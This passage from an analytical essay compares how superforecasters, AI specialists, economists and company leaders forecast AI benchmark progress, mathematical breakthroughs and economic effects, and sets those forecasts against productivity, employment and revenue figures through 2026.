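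In 2022, economists had very little evidence from real work, while AI specialists had years of rising test scores. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond didn't publish their first results until April 2023, and METR's time-horizon measurements were still more than two years away. Anyone waiting for workplace evidence in 2022 would have seen almost none, whether AGI was ten years away or a hundred.

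## Who was closer on AI capabilities

In 2022, AI specialists predicted near-term AI capabilities more accurately than superforecasters did, but both groups underestimated them. By 2025, superforecasters, economists and computer scientists made similar forecasts of benchmark scores, and most of those forecasts were also too low.

### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned tests of AI. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a reader has understood a long passage. The fourth question was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. It did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get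 right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had put on the actual outcome:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the three benchmark figures represent the chance of a score at least that high, unbiased forecasters would average about 50% over many such questions, because they would guess too low as often as too high. The experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%. The experts' figures may come from very few people, as they did on the tournament's AGI question.

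But over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Many of the questions were about energy, climate technology and weapons. The superforecasters' caution helped them on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

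Superforecasters seem to have doubted rapid technological change in general, which made them more accurate about hydrogen and less accurate about AI. This is a reasonable defence of their method but a weaker one of their AI forecasts, because AI test scores were already rising quickly in 2022.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

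### An earlier tournament on Metaculus

Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks before. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with prize money, and by June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias, but only because the errors cancelled out. The forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

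The second kind of error may have little to do with AI. Some computing-power questions covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. The benchmark error is more relevant, although Prieto points out that most of the questions closed before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after. The forecasts were also less accurate than usual for the site, despite the prizes. They were no worse for questions about two years ahead than for questions less than a year ahead.

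AI researchers' forecasts had not always been too late either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* finds that the 352 researchers who forecast 32 milestones in the 2016 survey were about right overall. By 2023, AI could write high-school essays but still couldn't fold laundry.

### LEAP's forecasts a year later

LEAP's panellists still underestimated AI progress when they made their first forecasts in the summer of 2025, although much better models were available by then than anyone outside the AI companies had seen in 2022.

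| Measure | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33%, just after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33%, just after the survey closed in December 2025 |
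| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* collected forecasts of AI scores on FrontierMath. The first-year forecasts were only moderately wrong. The typical expert gave a one in four chance of a score above 41% by the end of 2025, and AI came just short of that. The 2030 forecasts were far more wrong. The typical expert gave a one in four chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, but Todd reports a 2026 score above that level, more than four years early. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030. Superforecasters gave similar forecasts to the experts, and the public expected a score of just 50% by then.

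The programming result is less precise because it comes from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The problems also change over time, so scores on later sets could be lower. But the Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher regardless of later scores, so AI reached the experts' forecast for 2030 almost immediately. A quarter of superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, much higher than the typical expert's forecast.

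A more recent LEAP forecast may already be wrong too. In spring 2026 the median expert put the eight-hour software milestone in 2030, and the median superforecaster put it in 2028. By November, the best models had a 50% time horizon of about a working week in METR's tests. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, those models could do tasks of roughly seven to ten hours with 80% reliability. AI would then be at or near the milestone in 2026, and the superforecasters would have been closer than the experts.

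Economists on the panel did no worse than computer scientists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* makes 408 comparisons between the forecasts of economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers. It finds statistically significant differences in 32 of them, when chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences. Economists' forecasts for METR's 2025 programming trial were also almost identical to those of machine learning experts.

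In 2022, economists as a group may well have expected AI capabilities to advance more slowly than specialists did, but nobody collected comparable forecasts from them before 2025.

### The forecasts about mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest test, because a proof is either correct or not, and many open problems were famous long before AI existed.

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, OpenAI used AI to solve the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. That problem, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution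 of prime numbers, is also on the Millennium Prize list.

LEAP's panellists came closer, but their forecasts were still well off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed them in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and the least optimistic quarter gave 10% or less.

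All the expert groups, including the 60 economists, made similar forecasts on this question, as did the superforecasters and the public. The outsiders on LEAP therefore expected the most striking advance of the following year about as soon as the panel's computer scientists did. Their 60% chance by 2040 implies a median date in the 2030s, much sooner than the AI researchers surveyed nine months earlier had forecast. This comparison somewhat favours LEAP's panellists, because helping with a solution is easier than finding one alone, and AI had reached gold level at the Olympiad between the two surveys. Even after the Olympiad result, most panellists thought a solution before 2030 unlikely.

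The optimists' main evidence was the claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In January 2025 he thought it might take a year or a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which a rival company's AI solved about 20 months after he spoke. Sceptics cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. In this case Hassabis, despite his commercial interest, gave a much better forecast than the independent authority did.

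The sceptics had sensible reasons. A mathematician on the panel pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Others thought that such problems required new concepts, which AI built on language models could not invent. They knew a lot about what makes mathematics hard, but they could not work out from that how soon AI would overcome the difficulty.

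Some of the low forecasts may still prove right on a technicality. The institute's two-year rule prevents it from awarding the Navier–Stokes prize before late 2028, and the only earlier award took more than seven years. Dan Mayland's 2% for 2027 was therefore a good forecast of the official answer. However, the rule doesn't justify a median date of 2054.

Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who publicly predicted the advances in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

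### Forecasters who already expected AGI soon

Another group forecast benchmark scores more accurately. In a survey by the AI Digest, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, 421 people forecast scores for the end of 2025. Most had followed the organisers online. Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
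|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Although these forecasters were very bullish, they overestimated progress on only one benchmark, underestimated it on two, and were almost exactly right on the others. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, which it did.

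The AI Digest's forecasters predicted the FrontierMath score much more accurately than LEAP's experts, who answered later and should have known more. But the AI Digest told its forecasters that OpenAI's newest model had already scored 24%, while LEAP told its experts that the best score was 19%, from a test Epoch AI had run itself. The lower figure given to LEAP's experts could explain part of the difference.

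### Todd's scoring and the company leaders

In October 2026 Todd ranked these groups by how well they had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that events the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

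Todd is assessing a debate he took part in, and the conclusion that AI wasn't overhyped suits him. He sits on LEAP, and in March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, which many readers dismissed as repeating company hype. But he also reports errors in his own forecasts. He counts about three of the rough numbers in that article as on track and three or four as too slow. Of his five formal forecasts on LEAP, three were within the range he gave and two were far too slow. He did better than most on METR's 80% time horizon, forecasting six hours by the end of 2026.

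He blames two mistakes for most of his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains at low scores. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

He places superforecasters near the bottom, which fits the XPT, where they clearly expected slower progress than the experts did. It fits LEAP less well, because superforecasters and experts there gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath and the Millennium problems. Superforecasters were less accurate than experts on capabilities in 2022, but the gap had mostly closed by 2025. Most AI researchers also expected slower progress than occurred, and on mathematics the researchers surveyed in 2024 were further off than LEAP's superforecasters were in 2025.

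A less favourable record of the company leaders appears in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that grades well-known predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses included three by company heads:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code.
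- Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk of xAI had thought AI would probably be more intelligent than any single human by the end of that year.

The other miss was Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists.

Five predictions are a small sample, and a site that collects the loudest claims will find many that were too bold. Its grading also hides how large the errors were, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss, just like a median that is wrong by 28 years. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei seems to have been right about the direction but about a year early. Musk's prediction is harder to judge, because AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still do worse than an ordinary employee on many office tasks.

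The leaders' largest claims have not been settled yet. Amodei said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. Altman expected AGI before January 2029, when President Trump's term ends, and in August 2025 Hassabis expected it in five to ten years. These dates are up to nine years apart, so the leaders cannot all be close.

Todd also reports an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. At 80% of the scenario's pace, a development it places two years ahead would take two and a half years. That is a small error so far for a scenario that many people considered extreme, though most of its dramatic events come later.

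### When AI would match the forecasters

On one question about their own field, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than the experts or the public did. They predicted that AI would beat the human baseline on ForecastBench by 2028. When LEAP published those forecasts in February 2026, Good Judgment replied that superforecasters still led the test. By July, according to de Neufville, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters.

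A separate contest had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports on a match between ten professional forecasters from Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the professionals still finished ahead of every AI system.

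The 2028 forecast could still be right, because matching the best human forecasters is not the same as beating them. But it already looks more likely to be too late than too early. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people who simply extended the trend had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

### How many separate tests were there?

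The record covers many questions but provides much less independent evidence. Experts in the XPT gave each of the four AI outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who initially thought either group equally likely to be the one to trust on AI should become 98% confident in the experts. If all four outcomes had a single cause, the combined ratio would be nearer 2.8, the typical ratio for one question, and that person's confidence should rise only to about 74%.

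The second figure is probably more accurate, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, as Epoch AI also found. LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath, programming and time horizons probably all missed because the faster progress after 2024 continued. There may have been only two or three independent surprises since 2022, so luck could explain much of how the groups rank.

The forecasting questions resolved so far are also an unrepresentative sample. Organisers can settle a forecast about a benchmark within months, and benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that a computer can mark, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasts about household robots or year-long projects will take longer to score, and the sceptics may do better on them.

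### From test scores to AGI dates

Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions has so far been little help in judging whose long-range views to trust. In the XPT, accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with how likely forecasters thought various catastrophes were by 2100. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 also forecast the 2025 benchmarks no better than people who expected it later. A good overall record doesn't guarantee accuracy in a particular area either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions. Overall, events happened about as often as forecasters had predicted, but the forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

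These results compare forecasters with one another, so they can't reveal an error that nearly everyone made. If almost all forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, almost everyone has a reason to expect AGI sooner. How much sooner depends on what they think remains to be done. An expert might have expected AI to master FrontierMath in 2030 and AGI to follow 20 years later. AI mastered the benchmark about four years early, so if the expert still expects a 20-year gap, the AGI forecast moves only from 2050 to about 2046. It would move much further if the expert had thought the remaining problems were the same kind as those AI had just solved.

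The XPT's most direct test will come in 2030, when its organisers can check whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists gave it 9%. If he has, the specialists will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only about 1.09 times as much probability as the specialists (99% against 91%), which wouldn't be much evidence that they understood AI better.

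## Who was closer on economic effects

By 2026, AI could do more than nearly anyone had forecast, but the American economy was growing much as before. In the third quarter, output per hour was about 2% higher than a year earlier, close to the average rate since 1947, and unemployment was 4% in November. Economists who predicted small effects have been right so far, as have most other forecasters, including some who expect AGI soon. The record therefore doesn't yet show who understood the economics best.

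### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

Daron Acemoglu's calculation from April 2024 is the best-known low forecast. He multiplied four numbers to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) traces each number to its source.

Acemoglu first estimated the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could help with. He got 19.9%, using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of how much of each task in American occupations a language model could do. For the share of those tasks in which AI would be worth its cost, he used 23%, which Svanberg and colleagues had calculated for computer vision at the prices of the time.

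For the labour saved on each task, he averaged two experiments. ChatGPT had made people about 40% faster at professional writing, and an AI assistant had made customer-support staff 14% more productive, which gives 27%. Finally, labour accounts for only 57% of the cost of the exposed work. The result is

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%,

or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu thought even this might be too high. In his paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he points out that the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and that later gains will have to come from work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success.

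*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. His formula does leave out AI's effect on research, which in economic theory is the main source of explosive growth. This omission is serious in a forecast for 2050 but less so in one for the next few years.

### Where the higher estimates come from

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula and got 0.68 points a year. If we change Acemoglu's inputs to theirs one at a time, raising the exposed share of tasks from 20% to 60% lifts the estimate from 0.07 to 0.21 points. They also raise the share of those tasks where AI is profitable from 23% to 50%, because computing gets cheaper every year, and this lifts the estimate to 0.46. Raising the labour saving from 27% to 40% brings it to 0.68. Exposure has the largest proportional effect, and the 60% figure comes from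 a study that rated the abilities jobs require instead of their tasks.

The OECD's higher figures come almost entirely from assuming that AI will be used more widely and will save more than labour. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, assume a gain of 30% per task, hardly more than Acemoglu's. But they expect between 30% and about 60% of American firms to use AI in their core work by 2034, depending on whether it spreads like electricity, computers or mobile phones. They also count 50–80% of tasks in fields such as finance and software as exposed to AI. They don't reduce the gain by labour's share of costs, because people who finish sooner also need less time with computers and office space. They estimate a gain of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for the United States.

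That figure is for labour productivity, which usually rises more than TFP because firms also buy more equipment. In *Miracle or Myth?*, an earlier OECD study, a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points corresponded to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity. Haskel and Corrado put Acemoglu's forecast for labour productivity at 0.12 points, so part of the apparent gap between his forecast and the OECD's comes from comparing different measures.

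Goldman Sachs reached a high estimate even though its share of exposed tasks was close to Acemoglu's. The bank's *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* estimates that AI could automate about 25% of work tasks in rich countries. According to AI Frontiers, the bank projects an extra 1.5 points of productivity growth a year. Acemoglu's formula produces nearly the same gain, about 14% over ten years (0.25 × 100% × 0.57), if AI completely takes over a quarter of all tasks in that time at almost no cost. So the difference probably lies in how completely AI replaces labour and how widely firms use it. The bank's economists also expect no measurable effect on American GDP until 2027, and a boost to growth of only 0.4 points by 2034. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Briggs and Kodnani, 2023) describes a possible 7% rise in world GDP, which is a one-off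 gain in the level of output, not a growth rate.

In a Penn Wharton Budget Model study, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) keeps Acemoglu's 23% and starts with a slightly lower labour saving of 25%. But he puts the exposed share at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure, because he reads Eloundou and colleagues' ratings differently. They sorted tasks into five groups and, for convenience, scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. AI can do 50–90% of each task in the middle group. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took that group's score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do only half of each task, and left the group out. If Arnon is right, correcting this alone would double Acemoglu's forecast to about 0.14 points a year.

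| Estimate | Exposed share | Share of it where firms use AI | Gain per task | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 points (TFP) |
| Arnon | 40% | 23% at first | 25%, later 40% | 0.2 points at its peak in 2032 (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 points (TFP) |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US | 10–80%, by sector | 30–60% of firms by 2034 | 30% | 0.4–1.3 points (labour productivity) |
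| Goldman Sachs | 25% | – | – | 0.4 points by 2034 (GDP) |

Better models could make the gain per task much larger. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects an average productivity boost of 175% over the decade on tasks where people use AI, and a total gain of about 20%. Changing only the gain per task to 175% in Acemoglu's formula would give a total of less than 5%, so the study's other inputs must be higher too. Using 175% is also a problem because the formula takes savings, which can't exceed 100%. Somebody who becomes 175% more productive needs 36% of the original time, which is a saving of 64%.

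Evidence on how people use AI also gives higher estimates. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic applied Acemoglu's framework to records of real conversations with its Claude models and got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Anthropic sells Claude, but the data do show what people use it for. Jonathan Haskel and Carol Corrado instead based their estimate on how much firms invest in software, data and research. Their central estimate, given in a lecture abstract published by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, is up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

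### American productivity since ChatGPT

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures productivity in private business outside farming. The table shows average annual productivity growth over several periods, then growth in single years, using data from BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) and FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series.

| Period | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
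| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the weak decade before, but no faster than in the 1990s. Growth also slowed in 2025, while AI was getting much better and more people were using it.

US labour productivity grew at annual rates of 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4% in the second, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports much faster growth in the third quarter, though manufacturing productivity grew only 0.3%. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* shows ordinary growth over the year to the third quarter.

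Whether these figures appear to show an AI boom depends on the starting year. TFP growth averaged 1.3% from 2023 to 2025, more than double the rate from 2007 to 2019. But TFP fell by 1.1% in 2022, so some of the later growth was probably recovery. Including 2022 lowers the average to 0.7%, barely above the old rate. Such swings are normal because firms can't adjust their staff and machinery immediately when demand rises or falls.

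Figures for a single quarter are even less reliable. In early 2025, for example, American firms' rush to import goods before new tariffs distorted the output figures. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US Productivity Rebounds* warns that "one quarter does not a trend make", although the following May the institute wrote of a revival in *Q1 2026*.

Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's differ by about 0.6 percentage points of annual TFP growth. Suppose annual growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1 point, which is less than it varied from 2021 to 2025. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1/√n points, so telling the forecasts apart by two standard errors would take about 11 years of data. This assumes economists know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which they don't.

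BLS also keeps revising the figures. It raised its estimate of 2024 TFP growth in private business from 1.3% to 1.5%, a change nearly three times as large as the annual effect Acemoglu predicts. Quartz (2026) reported in June that BLS had cut first-quarter productivity growth from 0.8% to 0.3%, but by September the figure was back at 0.8%. BLS (2026) explains that new data on hours worked helped lift the average growth rate since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% in March. That month, Alex Imas wrote that revised figures were starting to show gains from AI. The average has since fallen to 2.1%.

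### Data centres and free chatbots

Building AI can raise GDP before anyone benefits from using it. If a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, American GDP rises by $4 billion that year even if the data centre then sits unused. Fast growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence that AI makes people more productive.

TFP is a better measure for this purpose than labour productivity because it subtracts the contribution of the extra equipment. Of the 2.2% growth in labour productivity in 2025, BLS attributes 0.9 points to more capital per hour worked, 0.4 to a more skilled and experienced workforce, and 0.8 to TFP (the parts don't add up to 2.2 because of rounding). Capital contributed slightly less than in 2024, so the data-centre boom had not yet produced a visible jump. But BLS has only rough figures for 2025, with six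 types of asset instead of the usual 90.

National accounts can also miss benefits, since free services add little to GDP. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists how much American chatbot users would want to be paid to give up AI for a month in 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both guessed an average of about $450. For 100 million users, that would be worth $540 billion a year. GDP was already missing most of the value of search engines, which people in 2019 experiments valued at more than $17,000 a year.

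### AI's own contribution

Nobody has directly measured how much of American productivity growth comes from AI. Arnon estimates that AI added 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity growth in 2025, because most firms had hardly begun to use it. He expects it to add 0.09 points in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030, and expects output to be 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would be without AI.

A rough calculation from usage gives a higher figure. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. If AI makes that work 25% more productive, and those tasks take up a similar share of working time, labour productivity would be about 1.4% higher. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT, that is just under half a point a year, or about a fifth of actual growth. But this assumes that people turn all the time they save into extra output.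 Many surely use some of it to have an easier day, so the true contribution was probably well below half a point a year.

The usage figure is still some evidence against Acemoglu's estimate. His inputs imply that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within a decade, but by this measure people were using it for a larger share of tasks within two years. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because he counted only tasks in which AI saves money and weighted them by their share of GDP. But he based his 23% on the cost of computer vision, and it now looks too low for chatbots that cost a few cents to use.

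### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists might detect AI's effects on employment sooner than its effects on productivity, because they can compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen made this comparison in 2025 for American workers. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other occupations after generative AI became widespread. Older workers saw little change.

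A relative decline of 13% can reflect a much smaller absolute decline. If employment fell by 6% in exposed occupations and grew by 8% in the others, the relative decline would be 1 − 0.94/1.08 ≈ 13%. The group is also small. If these workers made up 2% of the labour force, losing 13% of their jobs would affect about 0.26% of all workers.

Wages in the exposed jobs rose as employment fell, which is consistent with firms keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. But the timing also fits other explanations, since interest rates had risen sharply in 2022 and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

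Humlum and Vestergaard tested the AI explanation with Danish records. They found a similar decline among young workers, but it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners directly, firms that used it should have cut back more than others. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) reports that the two researchers also found only small effects of chatbots on earnings and hours.

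The Danish study is the stronger evidence about cause because it compares employers as well as occupations. But it doesn't rule out an effect from AI. A firm that doesn't use AI may still hire fewer beginners because it has lost customers to one that does, or because its managers expect to need fewer people soon. Denmark may also differ from the United States.

Other studies have found little change so far. According to Karger and colleagues, Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable. Arnon found that even in jobs that AI could do entirely, which make up about 1% of the total, employment was only 0.75% lower in 2024 than in 2021.

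Workers' share of output has changed more. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since BLS's records began in 1947. Acemoglu has argued that AI could raise productivity while reducing labour's share, so he would expect this. But the share began falling long before ChatGPT, and profits vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

### The warning of mass unemployment

In 2025, Dario Amodei warned of 10–20% unemployment within five years, and he has also said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The investor Vinod Khosla went further in 2025, predicting that AI would replace 80% of jobs by 2030, according to the Oman Observer.

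U.S. unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) describes stalled hiring, but not mass unemployment. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. U.S. employers hire about five million people a month. Goldman Sachs also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs beyond the usual trend.

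Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Executives may prefer to blame AI rather than their own mistakes, which critics call "AI-washing". Layoff figures also miss cases where a firm decides not to hire a graduate because of AI. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

Amodei's five years don't end until 2030, so his warning hasn't been proved wrong. For unemployment to reach even 10% by then, about ten million more people would have to be out of work, in a labour force of roughly 170 million. That is about 240,000 more each month, nearly 50 times the rate of layoffs that companies have attributed to AI. Unemployment rose faster than this in the recession of 2008 and 2009, so it could happen, but the increase would have to last almost twice as long. The study of young workers gives him some support because it found the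 decline where he said the damage would start, but the decline is far smaller than he predicted.

### Who is ahead so far

In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that sceptics of large economic effects were "winning on points". That was fair, and later figures still support it. Productivity growth is ordinary and unemployment is low. Business output rose by 2.5% in the year to the second quarter, compared with the 30% growth that Leopold Aschenbrenner thought possible by the end of the decade.

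The economists on the forecasting panels haven't been more accurate than the AI specialists or the superforecasters on growth up to 2030, because all three groups gave the same median forecast. Todd, who thinks AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, also expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while". The near-term record is therefore evidence against the boldest forecasts from company leaders and investors, but it is almost no help in judging forecasts for the late 2040s, where economists and specialists did disagree.

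Most forecasters did worse on the AI industry itself. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion by the end of the year may be too high. Customers are buying AI faster than expected, but $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad.

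The data can't yet show whether Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points or Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 is closer. Acemoglu's general result has been right so far, but at least one of his inputs looks out of date.

### A small effect or a delayed one

Small effects in 2026 are consistent with both a correct low forecast and the early stage of a boom that takes years to build, as firms reorganise and the hidden investment of the J-curve starts to pay off. The table compares Arnon's projection with a hypothetical boom in which AI's contribution to annual TFP growth doubles every year.

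| Year | Arnon's projection | Invented boom |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.01 points | 0.05 points |
| 2027 | 0.09 points | 0.20 points |
| 2030 | 0.18 points | 1.60 points |

The two paths differ by only 0.04 points in 2025, which is too small to detect in any statistic. By 2030 the boom would be adding slightly more than computers did in the mid-1990s, when they contributed about 1 to 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth, according to Filippucci and colleagues. Even then, TFP might not show which path the economy was on. The two paths differ by about 0.6 points when averaged over 2027 to 2030, while ordinary variation gives a four-year average a standard error of about 0.5. A forecast of 10% or 30% growth would be much easier to check.

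Faster growth could also fade. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technologies like the light bulb, which raise productivity growth only until everyone has them, from technologies whose effects last longer. Two or three years of strong growth around 2030 wouldn't show which kind AI is.

Another measure, the share of a typical worker's tasks that AI can automate, could show more clearly by 2030 who was closer. Acemoglu told The Irish Times (*Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity*, 2024) that he would reconsider if that share reached roughly 40%. His forecast depends on most work staying too hard for AI, so reaching that level would undermine it even if GDP had not yet responded.

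Another test is whether firms that rely heavily on AI pull ahead of similar firms that don't. If they do while national productivity stays flat, slow adoption is the likely explanation, and larger gains should follow as other firms catch up. If even heavy users gain little, wider adoption won't help much. The Danish study is an early example of this comparison. Its small effects favour the low forecasts, but it tested chatbots rather than the agents of 2026.

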